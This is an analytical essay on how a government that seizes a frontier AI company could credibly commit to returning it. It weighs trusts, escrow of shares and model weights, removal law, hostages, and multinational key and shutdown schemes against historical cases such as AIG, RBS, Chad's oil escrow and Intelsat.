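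A trust also doesn't give a government legal authority it lacks. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, sued over how the government had acquired its stake in AIG. In 2015 a judge of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the New York Fed had no power to demand the stock, and that routing it through a trust changed only the form of the deal. He awarded no damages, since AIG's shareholders would probably have lost everything in a bankruptcy. An appeals court threw out the ruling in 2017 because the claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders.

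### Who sold the AIG shares

The trust never sold a share to a private buyer. It ended on January 14, 2011, when AIG repaid the New York Fed and reorganized its debts to the government. The trustees exchanged their stock for about 563 million common shares and transferred them to the Treasury, which also converted most of its own preferred stock into common shares. The Treasury then directly held about 1.66 billion shares, or 92% of AIG. This complied with the agreement, which required the trustees to "sell or otherwise dispose of" the stock without specifying a recipient.

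The Treasury sold all its shares in six offerings between May 2011 and December 2012, at prices from $29 to $32.50 a share. It reported that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had together made $22.7 billion on the rescue.

The company's recovery explains this exit better than the trust does, although the share price had fallen sharply in early 2011 and the first offering was only 27 cents above the $28.73 a share that the Treasury needed to break even. The Treasury still sold because it had little use for an insurance company and the bailout was unpopular with voters. In the handover condition, B (the gain from keeping control) was close to zero once the Treasury could sell without a loss. A frontier AI developer would be much more useful to a government than an insurer.

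The trust may have helped indirectly. In 2009 the trustees backed several new directors, and in June 2010 the board turned down a reduced offer of about $30 billion for AIG's Asian life insurance business. AIG sold shares in the business on the stock market instead, raising about $35 billion by the end of 2012. An official worried about the next election might have taken the $30 billion, though nobody can say whether a board elected by the Treasury would have decided differently.

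In June 2009 Senators Bob Corker, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed moving the government's large bailout holdings to independent trustees. Their bill, which never became law, would have required the trustees to sell the holdings by December 24, 2011. The trustees could have kept them longer if they told Congress that selling would not bring the best return.

Enforcing that deadline strictly would have cost the public roughly $12 billion, before counting the drop in price from selling so many shares at once. In late December 2011, AIG traded at a little over $23 a share, which made the Treasury's remaining shares worth about $34 billion. The Treasury sold them over the following year for about $46 billion. But the escape clause would have let trustees delay whenever the price was low, as almost all prices are in a crisis. Requiring the trustees to sell, say, a tenth of the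 original holding every quarter would spread the risk of selling at a low price without giving anyone a reason to wait.

### Britain's two banks

Britain's bank rescues allow a cleaner comparison, because the same body managed the government's shares in two large banks. The Treasury set up UK Financial Investments (UKFI) in November 2008 as a wholly owned company, not a trust. UKFI's board, which included experienced financiers, was supposed to manage the shares commercially and at arm's length from ministers, and to plan their sale, but ministers kept the final say over any sale.

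The government put £20.3 billion into Lloyds and held about 43% of it at the peak. UKFI began selling in September 2013, once the share price had passed what the government paid, and sold the last shares in May 2017, by which time the government had recovered about £21.2 billion. The government put £45.5 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and held up to 84% of it. RBS recovered much more slowly. The first shares sold for 330 pence each in August 2015, though the government had paid about 500 pence on average. It sold its last shares in the bank, which had been renamed NatWest in 2020, on May 30, 2025. It had recovered about £35 billion, a loss of roughly £10.5 billion, not counting the cost of borrowing the money.

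Both banks had the same shareholder with the same instructions, but one exit took eight years longer because of the banks' finances and ministers' reluctance to sell at a loss. UKFI also seems to have had limited independence. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards described it as a fig leaf for direct government control of RBS.

The US Treasury held its General Motors and Citigroup shares directly until it sold them, although it had considered putting the Citigroup shares in a trust.

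| Company | Who held the shares | Largest stake | Last shares sold | Government's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | Treasury | about a third | December 2010 | gain of about $12 billion |
| AIG | Trust until January 2011, then Treasury | 92% | December 2012 | gain of $22.7 billion |
| General Motors | Treasury | 61% | December 2013 | loss of about $10 billion |
| Lloyds | UKFI | 43% | May 2017 | gain of about £0.9 billion |
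| RBS/NatWest | UKFI, then its successor | 84% | May 2025 | loss of about £10.5 billion |

Five cases can't settle much, but governments clearly didn't need an independent holder to exit, and having one didn't make exits faster. The Treasury sold its General Motors shares at a loss in under five years without using a trust. All five governments' promises were also easy to keep, because officials mostly wanted to be rid of the shares.

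### Which trustees a president can fire

American law on which officials the president may fire changed on June 29, 2026. Congress has often created commissions whose members the president may remove only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Those words protected the members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, because keeping her was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

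In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the president's firing of an FTC commissioner. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises that power on the president's behalf. The decision overruled a 1935 case that had protected FTC commissioners from being fired at will.

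On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could stay in office while the lawsuit over her firing continued. Trump had accused her of mortgage fraud. The Court held that a governor must get notice and a chance to respond, and that the "cause" for removal must show unfitness for the job. Roberts justified the different treatment on the ground that the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the central banks Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, which were also independent of the president.

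A commission that Congress created to hold AI shares would probably fall under *Slaughter*. Its defenders could argue that voting shares isn't executive power, since any shareholder can do it. The opinion leaves some room for this argument, because Roberts noted that Congress can create bodies with no executive power, such as the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University. But he wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. A commission that used federal property to make AI firms follow public policy would resemble the FTC much more than the Boy Scouts. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects more lawsuits over which agencies count as executive.

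If a court struck down the commissioners' protection against being fired, it would probably leave the rest of the law standing, as the Supreme Court has done in earlier cases. The commission would keep its shares and votes, but the president could fire its members. The firm's owners would then be worse off than with no commission, because the president would control the votes while the commission still looked independent. Congress could guard against this with a clause that makes the state's shares non-voting if a court strikes down that protection.

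The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could also require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. If a seven-member commission needed five votes and no party could hold more than four seats, the president's party would need at least one vote from outside it. But a president could fire the other members and leave their seats empty, so that the commission couldn't act. The state would then keep the shares indefinitely if selling them required a commission vote. Empty seats would make the exit more certain if an outside bank had to sell the shares on the handover date unless the commission voted to delay.

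### Private trustees

Private trustees are better protected from removal by the president than commissioners, because they need not hold public office. Like AIG's trustees, they could be private citizens who work under a contract and have only a shareholder's powers. The president can fire executive officers but has no general right to fire a private person from a private job.

Courts would still examine how much control the government has over a trust, whatever the law calls it. In 1995 the Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the passenger railroad, as part of the government in a free speech case, even though Congress had declared it a private company. Congress had created Amtrak by a special law to serve public goals, and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. A trust for AI shares could also be treated as part of the government if officials chose its trustees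 indefinitely. A trust that had to close after two years would look less like a permanent arm of the state, so an exit date might also help protect the trustees' independence.

*Cook* offers some support for private control of public shares. The government owned part of the First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, but the directors answered only to the private stockholders. Alexander Hamilton wanted this so that the bank could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies," as a trust for an AI firm would also have to do. The modern equivalent would be to let the firm's private shareholders choose the trustees, or to have the trustees vote the state's shares in proportion to the other shareholders' votes. A controlling stake would then give the government no extra influence over the board.

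The Federal Reserve could also appoint the trustees again, since the president can't fire its governors at will. This would stretch the reasoning in *Cook*, which rests on keeping politics out of monetary policy. If the Federal Reserve also decided who controlled the AI industry, presidents would have a much stronger reason to attack its independence, and the legal case for that independence would be weaker.

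Even if no president can fire the trustees, Congress can change the law that governs their work. If the Treasury is the only beneficiary, Congress can dissolve the trust without owing compensation, because it takes nothing from a private person. Making the former owners beneficiaries too would protect them better. The trust could give the Treasury the income and any sale proceeds, and give the former owners a right to buy back the shares at a fixed price on the handover date. That right would be property, so the Constitution would require the government to compensate them if Congress dissolved the trust.

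### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

The most detailed American plan for public ownership of AI firms is Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), introduced on June 18, eleven days before the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. The bill is designed to keep the shares in public ownership, with no expiry date and no duty to sell. It therefore tests whether public shareholders can be independent of the president, but offers no evidence about how a government would give up its shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

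The bill would require companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue to pay a tax in newly issued stock. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the government, which would then own half. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* notes that this would override the usual requirement that boards or shareholders approve new stock. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would owe the government a matching number. Unlike the government's stake in Intel, this one could not shrink as the company issued new stock.

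A public fund would hold the shares, and a new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote them. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House speaker's. No more than four could belong to one party. Members could not own any stake in the AI firms, and they could not work for one for five years after leaving the commission. The commission would publish its votes every quarter, whereas AIG's trustees only had to report theirs to the New York Fed.

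Several details leave the commission open to presidential control. It would be inside the Treasury Department. Its members would be protected from removal by the same wording that the Supreme Court struck down for the FTC. Their five-year terms would not be staggered, so if the first seven took office together, one president could replace all of them at about the same time. When the majority leader and the speaker belong to the president's party, as they often do, their lists would do little to limit the president's choice.

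The commission would also have a much broader job than AIG's trustees had. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* explains that it would use its votes to block decisions that harm the public. It would also appoint as many representatives to each company's board as its shares allowed. These representatives would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this hurt the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it. AIG's agreement was meant to separate the state's investment from control of the company, but this bill deliberately combines them because Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

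Someone who shares that goal could reasonably see accountability to an elected president as an advantage, but a president who could fire the commissioners would control half the votes in every leading AI company. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competing firms, but commissioners who could lose their jobs overnight might not insist on that rule. OpenAI's idea of a fund holding 5% of each company carries less of this risk, because a 5% holder can rarely win a vote alone.

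The bill would also make a later exit harder. Its sponsors estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for every American. Once people were used to the payments, a Congress that sold the shares would have to explain why the payments had stopped. Social Security became hard to repeal in the same way, but here public support for the payments would protect state ownership rather than a handover.

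The money may be harder to raise than the estimate suggests, because fast-growing AI firms usually pay small dividends or none. Under the bill, the fund does not have to sell shares to make its payments. Unless it sold some, it would need the companies to pay out far more cash, and the commission would have the votes to push for that. A government that depended on this income would have another reason to keep control, which raises B.

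### What trustees can't see

Trustees need to know what the firm is doing, and at an AI firm under state control much of that may be secret. The executive branch decides who gets a security clearance, and courts rarely question its decisions. An administration that couldn't fire a trustee could therefore suspend the trustee's clearance, so that the trustee had to vote on secret projects without seeing information about them. Under the AIG agreement, trustees could ask the New York Fed for information, but the Fed had no duty to answer.

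A trust for an AI firm could require the government to grant every trustee a security clearance before the trust receives any shares, and could provide that the state's votes lapse while any trustee's clearance is suspended. Officials would then gain nothing by withholding or suspending a clearance to keep a trustee uninformed. These terms protect only the trustees' voting power, which lets them refuse to elect a director but not recover model weights already on a government server.

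## Escrow of shares and model weights

An escrow agent has much less freedom than a trustee. When someone buys a house, the agent holds the buyer's money and must pay it to the seller once the deed arrives, even if the buyer has had second thoughts. Similarly, the owners' shares in an AI firm could go to a custodian, such as a large bank, which would have to return them on a fixed date without asking the government again.

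No published plan for AI firms seems to include such an escrow. Neither Senator Sanders's bill nor the 5% stake that OpenAI has discussed provides for returning the shares. Axios reports that OpenAI's shares might go into Trump accounts, investment accounts for American children created by a 2025 law. Such an escrow isn't hard to design, though, because lawyers already use all its parts.

1. On the day of the takeover, the owners transfer their shares to the custodian. They keep the right to any dividends, and the government pays them rent for the control it takes.
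2. The custodian gives the government a proxy, which is the right to vote the shares, for two years.
3. The owners, the firm and the government sign the release instruction that same day. It names the date and the recipients, and no signer can withdraw it alone.
4. On the release date the proxy expires and the custodian returns the shares.

The government never owns the shares under this design, so it doesn't have to find a buyer or agree on a price. It also has no trustees to replace.

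### Who certifies that the condition is met

A date is the easiest condition for a custodian to apply because it requires no judgment. If the shares return "when the emergency is over" or "when the firm's security is adequate," someone has to certify that this has happened, and the escrow adds little if that person is a cabinet secretary.

The United States and Iran faced this problem in January 1981, when Iran was holding 52 Americans and the United States had frozen Iran's assets. Under the Algiers Accords, almost $8 billion of those assets went into an escrow account at the Bank of England, in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once Algeria certified that the Americans had left Iran, its central bank released the money, partly to Iran and partly to banks that Iran owed.

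Algeria only had to confirm that a plane had taken off. Deciding whether an AI firm can protect its models from foreign spies takes judgment, and much of the evidence may be secret. A safer design would use a fixed date and let outside security experts delay it once, by perhaps six months, if they found a specific fault.

Disputes can also delay release under an ordinary escrow agreement. If the two sides give conflicting instructions, the agent can usually keep the property, or hand it to a court, until a judge decides. A government could dispute the release and keep voting the shares for years while the case went on. To prevent this, the proxy should end on the release date even if the custodian still has the shares. The agreement could also require the custodian to release the shares before the dispute is settled, much as a bank must pay on a letter of credit when it receives the right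 documents.

### A custodian within the government's reach

Congress could pass a law ordering an American custodian not to release the shares, and a president might try to do the same with an emergency order. A bank would almost certainly obey. The owners could sue, but they would probably receive money years later rather than the firm.

Placing the shares with a custodian in Zurich wouldn't help much because, unlike gold in a foreign vault, shares in an American company are worth only what American courts will enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware law treats a company's stock as located in Delaware for questions of ownership, wherever the certificates are. Congress could order either company to cancel the Swiss bank's shares and register new ones in the government's name.

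### Dilution and stripping before release

Even if the custodian returns every share, the owners may not get their firm back. Suppose the owners' 100 escrowed shares are all the shares in the firm. The state votes them, so it can approve the issue of 150 new shares to itself. On the release date the owners receive all 100 of their shares, as promised, but their part of the vote is now only

100 / (100 + 150) = 0.40, or 40%.

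The state has the other 60% and still chooses the board.

The owners' financial loss depends on how much the state paid for its shares. If the firm was worth $1 trillion and the state paid nothing, the owners' shares are now worth $400 billion. If the state paid the full price of $10 billion a share, it put $1.5 trillion into the firm, and the owners' shares are still worth $1 trillion. The owners have lost control in both cases, but in the second case a court that awards damages for financial loss might award them very little.

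A ban on new shares would prevent this, but AI firms need a lot of new capital and might not be able to go two years without it. An escrow could instead borrow the matching-share rule from Sanders's bill and use it to protect the owners. If the state issued itself n shares, the custodian would receive another n for the owners, whose part of the vote would be

(100 + n) / (100 + 2n).

This is always more than half. With 150 new shares for each side, it is 62.5%.

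The owners could also keep some votes. The government's proxy might cover the choice of directors and the release of new models, while the owners still voted on new shares, mergers, large sales and changes to the company's charter.

A state that can't issue shares may still be able to strip the firm of its assets. The directors it elected could sell data centers to a federal agency, give the Pentagon an exclusive license to the newest model, or borrow heavily from the Treasury with the weights as collateral. The owners would then regain full ownership of a company with little of value left. The list of decisions reserved for owners therefore has to include licenses and loans as well as sales.

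The state can also divide a company by law. Sanders's bill would give large AI companies 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses, according to the U.S. Senate summary. If a company split in two while its shares were in escrow, an agreement that mentioned only the original shares might return just one of the two businesses to the owners. The agreement should cover any stock, cash or other property that replaces what the owners deposited.

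### Locking the weights

Customers that depend on a small software supplier may already ask it to deposit its source code with an escrow agent, who releases the code if the supplier goes bankrupt. An AI firm under state control could deposit its newest weights every week, so that the owners could be sure of getting the current model. Someone would have to test each deposit, because a damaged or outdated file would be useless. Escrow also would not prevent the state from keeping its own copies.

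The weights have to be unusable without a key to limit what the state can do with its copies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a method called model locking, in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training and nobody can run the model outside approved machines until an oversight body supplies the key. The paper suggests watching for unauthorized public releases to catch cheating. That might expose a company, but it wouldn't reveal a government secretly using an unlocked model for surveillance.

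A scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 splits a key among several holders so that any k of them can recover it together, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. If k is 2, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the line. One point doesn't reveal the key, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. Two points determine the line, and therefore the key. The owners, the government and a court could each hold a point, so the government would need one of the others to help it recover the key.

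This protects a stored model better than one in use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses several ways to run a model without giving anyone all of it. In model splitting, for example, each party holds a different part of the model's parameters, so the model runs only if they all take part. Other methods compute on encrypted numbers or rely on a protected area inside the chip. Computing on encrypted numbers is far too slow for a frontier model that agencies use all day. A chip with a protected area would probably have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controlled the building might then find a way to copy them.

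### Hostages

A government can also make its promise more believable by depositing something of its own. The economist Oliver Williamson called such deposits hostages in *Credible Commitments* (1983). In his model, a manufacturer buys special equipment to serve one customer, which may later cancel the order. The customer therefore deposits something it will lose by canceling. If that loss equals the cost of the equipment, the customer cancels only when the goods are worth less to it than the remaining cost of making them.

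A hostage adds to K, the cost of breaking the promise. In the earlier example, a deposit of $100 billion would raise K from $50 billion to $150 billion. In 45% of crises, K would then exceed the gain from keeping control, so the chance of handover would rise from 75% to about 86%.

The deposit has to be out of the government's reach. Treasury bonds would be a poor choice, since they are promises by the same government. Gold or foreign currency in another country's central bank would reassure the owners more, but the government would then have to trust that country not to freeze the deposit. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after it invaded Ukraine.

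Williamson worried that the holder of a hostage might seize it on a pretext. He wrote that a king who loves two daughters equally should hand over the ugly one, because the other side will be less tempted to keep her. Owners who stood to collect $100 billion if the government missed the handover date might likewise try to make it miss. A better hostage would be valuable to the government and worthless to the owners. The government's own access to the firm's models comes close. If federal agencies needed a new key from the custodian every month, and the custodian stopped issuing keys after a missed handover, the government would lose tools it relied on and the owners would gain nothing directly. This wouldn't work if the government had a copy of the models that ran without a key.

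A hostage is also weaker if the depositor has to keep adding to it. The Algiers Accords put $1 billion of Iran's money in an account to pay Americans who won claims against Iran, and Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. Iran stopped doing so in the 1990s, and in 2000 the tribunal that heard the claims ruled that Iran had breached the accords.

### Chad's oil money in London

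Chad is a more direct test, because its government tried to get out of an escrow while the money was still coming in. In 2000 the World Bank agreed to help finance a pipeline from the oil fields of southern Chad through Cameroon to the sea. ExxonMobil led the group of companies that built it. Chad was one of the poorest countries in the world, and the bank feared that the country's leaders would waste the oil income or spend it on weapons.

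Chad had therefore passed a law in 1999 that controlled the money. The government's direct revenue from the oil went into a Citibank escrow account in London, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chad's Oil Troubles*. The law reserved a tenth for a savings fund for future generations and most of the rest for priorities such as schools, health and roads.

Oil revenue and the government's need for it then rose sharply. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009) reports that planners had expected an oil price of about $15 a barrel, but the price averaged $65 from 2004 to 2007. War had broken out in neighboring Darfur, and President Idriss Déby faced rebels at home. On December 29, 2005, Chad changed the law, abolishing the savings fund, taking the $36 million in it, and adding security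 to the list of priorities.

The bank responded a week later by freezing the government's withdrawals from the London account. It also stopped lending to Chad, including about $124 million promised but not yet paid, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006). Chad threatened to halt oil production. At the government's request, the oil companies stopped paying into the account for a time, and the lenders agreed to waive the requirement. One person told the evaluators that the account's safeguards had turned out to be flimsy.

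In July 2006 the two sides made a new agreement. Chad promised to spend 70% of its whole budget on the priority areas, which no longer included security, and the bank lifted the freeze. Chad spent about 58% of its budget on those areas in 2007.

Rebels reached the capital in February 2008. Déby declared a state of emergency and gave himself the power to approve the budget by decree, without the oversight committee or the World Bank. The bank suspended its lending again, but it could no longer freeze the oil money because, according to Arbogast (2009) in *Project Financing & Political Risk Mitigation*, the 2006 agreement had let most of the revenue flow to Chad automatically. That September Chad repaid the bank's $65.7 million in loans, which was less than two weeks of its oil revenue at the time, and the bank's role in its oil sector ended.

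The custodian could block money that had reached London and not yet left. It couldn't recover money already in Chad, make the companies keep paying in, or stop Chad from changing the law. But the freeze did bring the government back to negotiations.

Arbogast, a former treasurer of Exxon Mobil Chemical, thinks a design that kept more of the money abroad and had a rule for sharing out a windfall might have survived. The evaluators concluded that no design could have met the program's goals without the government's commitment. Their view fits the figures better. In 2006 the bank was withholding $124 million from the government, but by 2008 the government was earning more than that from oil every month. A larger penalty might have worked for longer, but the bank could not impose one.

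Escrow would keep an AI firm's shares out of the government's reach, like the money in London, but the government could still use weights on its own servers, like the money already in Chad. If it ran the firm, it could also stop depositing new weights, just as the companies stopped depositing oil revenue.

### Keys and switches in other countries

Other governments can resist pressure that would make a bank give in, so some proposals give them part of the enforcement. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that the United States build AGI jointly with eight allies: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would develop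 the AGI under contract.

If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each of the nine founding members a part. Two-thirds of the members, or six countries, would have to agree to unlock the weights, so the United States could not do it even with the other four English-speaking members. Half of the computing capacity would be outside the United States, and leaders of all nine countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centers. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing full control once AGI exists.

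MacAskill also drafts a treaty in plain English, but the text includes neither the split weights nor the switches. The treaty is meant to be interim, with a definitive one to follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. Until then, the United States would have 52% of the equity. Votes are allocated by equity, and passing the project's intellectual property to a private company would need two-thirds of the vote. The United States alone could therefore block a return to private ownership.

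It might also be able to approve one by itself. Companies and other outside investors could buy up to 23% of the equity, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought all of it, and only voting equity counted, the American share of the vote would be

52 / 77 = 0.675, or 67.5%,

which is just over two-thirds. MacAskill's main proposal closes this gap by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty leaves that condition out. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong and offers them so that others can improve on them.

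A firm that regained its independence from such a project might struggle to use it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which discusses a similar American-led partnership, suggests that the most advanced chips could go to the partnership first, or even exclusively. The firm would then have its shares and weights but be unable to train a competitive successor to its models.

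In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) prefers to keep AI in ordinary companies and make them hard to nationalize. People and governments around the world would buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Each company would put some of its data centers and model weights abroad. Rich and powerful Americans would own shares too, so they would lose money if their government seized the company.

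Bostrom also suggests using overseas holding companies for some intellectual property, as oil companies do in unstable countries. Congress could probably defeat some of these structures. Under Sanders's bill, companies that move offshore to avoid its stock tax would still owe it if they were managed from the United States or if most of their shareholders stayed the same.

The technical part of Bostrom's plan is harder to undo through legislation. Each of M countries would have a cryptographic key and would regularly send a signed message to the company's American data centers. The machines would keep running only while at least N messages arrived. To stop them, M − N + 1 countries would have to withhold their messages, or six countries if M is 9 and N is 4. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares this kind of shared control over AI computing with the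 locks on nuclear weapons, which more than one authorized person must open.

Bostrom's measures are meant to prevent a takeover, but they could also help end one. Foreign shareholders would also be waiting for the custodian to return their shares, and their governments could withhold the messages until it did. Machines abroad would also reduce B, the government's gain from keeping control. Suppose half the data centers are abroad and this halves B. In the running example, B in a crisis then lies between $30 billion and $130 billion. With K at $50 billion, the chance of handover rises from 75% to 80%. If the government has also deposited the $100 billion hostage, K is $150 billion, which exceeds B in even the worst crisis, so the government always hands over the firm.

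Those figures are optimistic, because half the machines may give the government much more than half the value. It could cut off ordinary customers and run a model at full strength for the military on a fraction of the firm's computers.

Foreign governments may also have little interest in protecting the owners. Arbogast describes how Exxon tried to protect its oil fields in Malaysia in 1978 by borrowing from banks that the Malaysian government needed. When oil prices soared, Malaysia demanded higher taxes. The banks made sure their own loans were safe and left Exxon to pay. Countries with keys to an AI firm's data centers might likewise settle for cheap access to its models and let the American government keep the shares.

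The World Bank fought much harder in Chad, but mainly to save a plan it had designed and hoped to repeat elsewhere. The oil companies benefited because Chad concentrated on getting access to its own money in London, and their contracts stayed almost unchanged.

### How Intelsat reduced American control

MacAskill takes Intelsat as his model, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its interim agreement of 1964 gave the United States 61% of the votes through Comsat, a private company that Congress had created. As new members joined, the existing members' shares could shrink by no more than 17%, so the American share could not fall below 50.6%. Important decisions needed a total vote at least 12.5 percentage points larger than the largest member's share, so the United States could block them but couldn't make them alone.

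The interim agreement committed its members to negotiate a permanent one, which they aimed to bring into force by January 1, 1970. Talks began in 1969 and were difficult, and the permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. It limited any member to 40% of the votes on the board, however much that member had invested, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote. Comsat gave up its management role over the following years. By the 1980s the American share was around a quarter.

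The United States did give up its majority, three years late and without an outside custodian. The interim agreement stayed in force until its replacement was ready, so the United States could have kept control by refusing to compromise. But a satellite network is of little use without ground stations in other countries, and those countries could refuse to connect or build their own systems. The Soviet Union and its allies built one, Intersputnik. Members' shares also depended on how much they used the network, and other countries' use was growing.

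An AI developer depends less on other countries' consent once it has its chips. A data center in Texas can serve the American government without a foreign partner. If AI made the American economy grow much faster than those of its allies, the United States would also have less reason to share control at the end of MacAskill's interim period than at the start.

### Would the United States agree?

Chad accepted the escrow because it could not get its oil to market without the World Bank. The United States has no such need, and a president who had just taken over an AI firm for national security reasons would probably refuse to let foreign leaders switch off its models. A refusal would be even more likely if the military depended on the models.

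MacAskill replies that allies could offer to share the cost, provide researchers and guarantee the supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold equipment, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought admits that many of these demands look unlikely today, but expects countries to behave differently if they believe AGI is near and fear losing all their power to whoever builds it. That fear could also make American leaders more determined to keep control. The best chance of agreement is probably before a takeover, while the United States still wants its allies' money and chips.

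Security is a separate obstacle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping a model's weights in a small number of places, and warns that protecting them from the most capable states could take many years. Bostrom's and MacAskill's plans both put data centers in several countries, which gives spies more buildings and employees to target. Splitting an encrypted model is safer than copying it, because a thief who steals one part can't run the model.

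The number of countries needed to trigger a shutdown matters for the same reason. Suppose that an enemy has a 10% chance of stealing each of nine countries' keys, independently. If any one key could shut down the data centers, the chance that the enemy could do so would be

1 − 0.9⁹ = 0.61, or 61%.

If six keys were needed, an enemy attack would have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of succeeding. A high threshold makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it also requires six governments to agree to act if the United States misses the handover date.

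### Seizing the machines first

The United States would have soldiers and engineers close to the data centers, while the other countries would have only a remote switch. If the machines needed a new set of messages every day, a government that seized them would have one day before they stopped. It could use that day to try to disable the switch, or it could build other data centers without the switch well in advance, and would then need to copy the decrypted weights only once.

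Foreign governments might respond by disabling other American computers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a mutual veto in which each bloc of countries can shut down much of the others' AI computing through operating licenses built into the hardware. But the paper warns that this may not be enough if one side pulls far ahead technologically and economically. Better AI might also bring military advantages without new physical weapons, which would leave the other countries little time to react.

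Bostrom's last resort is for foreign governments to seize the data centers on their own soil. The American government would lose those data centers and perhaps some model weights, so the threat might discourage it from breaking its promise. If it broke the promise anyway and the foreign governments seized the data centers, it would keep the rest of the firm, and the owners would still not have their shares.

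## Whether investors would believe a promise of exit

Investors can act on their doubts long before the handover date. If they think a government might keep control of an AI firm, they will pay less for its shares today, and the firm's staff will value being paid in shares less.

Suppose a share will be worth $100 if the government hands the firm back and $20 if it stays. If investors put the chance of a handover at h and care only about the average outcome, they will pay

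100h + 20(1 − h) = 20 + 80h.

In the running example, the government had a 75% chance of leaving when K, the cost of breaking its promise, was $50 billion, so a share would sell for $80. Raising K to $120 billion lifted the chance to 82.5%, which would raise the price to $86. The share price therefore gives a rough, continuous estimate of how far investors believe the promise, though in practice they would also disagree about what a share is worth if the government leaves ($100 here) or stays ($20).

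### What doubt costs the firm

A firm whose shares sell for $80 instead of $100 has to sell 25% more of them to raise the same amount of money. The effect on new projects could be worse. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and will be worth $11 billion to its owners after a handover, but only a fifth of that, $2.2 billion, if the state keeps control. With a 75% chance of handover, it is worth $8.8 billion on average, so nobody will pay for it. Investors would need to believe the chance was at least 89%. The government loses too, because it wanted the data center.

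This doubt affects staff more than investors, because a fund can hold shares in hundreds of companies while a researcher may have most of their savings in one. Economists often model this caution by assuming that people care equally about each doubling of their wealth. On that assumption, a researcher with all their wealth in the firm's shares would value each share at 100^h × 20^(1 − h) dollars.

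| Chance of handover | Value of a share to a large fund | Value to a researcher with nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $60 | $45 |
| 75% | $80 | $67 |
| 82.5% | $86 | $75 |
| 95% | $96 | $92 |

At 75%, the firm would have to grant this researcher about 50% more shares to make up for the doubt. A rival that the government had not taken over could offer cash instead.

Some of the discount can appear before any takeover. If investors see a 10% chance that the state will take over a firm, and a 75% chance that it would then leave, a share otherwise worth $100 would be worth $98. On OpenAI's reported valuation of about $1.4 trillion, that 2% discount is about $28 billion. If investors were sure that the state would never leave, the share would be worth $92. Owners therefore gain from a believable exit promise even if no takeover happens.

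The discount could also help cause a takeover, because a firm that can't sell shares at a decent price is more likely to need a rescue. Something like this may have happened in 2008 to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the center of the American mortgage market. Their shares fell from $25–$30 in April to below $10 in mid-July, according to the Dallas Fed's *After the bust, the long road to housing finance reform*. Freddie Mac never raised the new capital it had promised in March, and the government took over both companies in September. Mortgage losses were a major cause of the fall, so the share prices don't show how much of it came from fear of the government.

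### The "time out" at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders, bundle them into securities and guarantee the payments. Congress created both companies, but private shareholders owned them. In 2008 the companies lost more than they had earned in the previous 37 years combined, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Collins v. Yellen* (2021).

On September 7, 2008, their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), put Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship, a legal process in which an official runs a troubled company in place of its directors and shareholders. In *Statement of FHFA Director James B. Lockhart* (2008), the director said the objective was to return the companies to normal business. According to FHFA's *Questions and Answers on Conservatorship* (2008), shareholders would keep their rights in the stock's "financial worth,"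 and the director would end the conservatorship after deciding the companies were safe and solvent again, but the agency gave no date for this.

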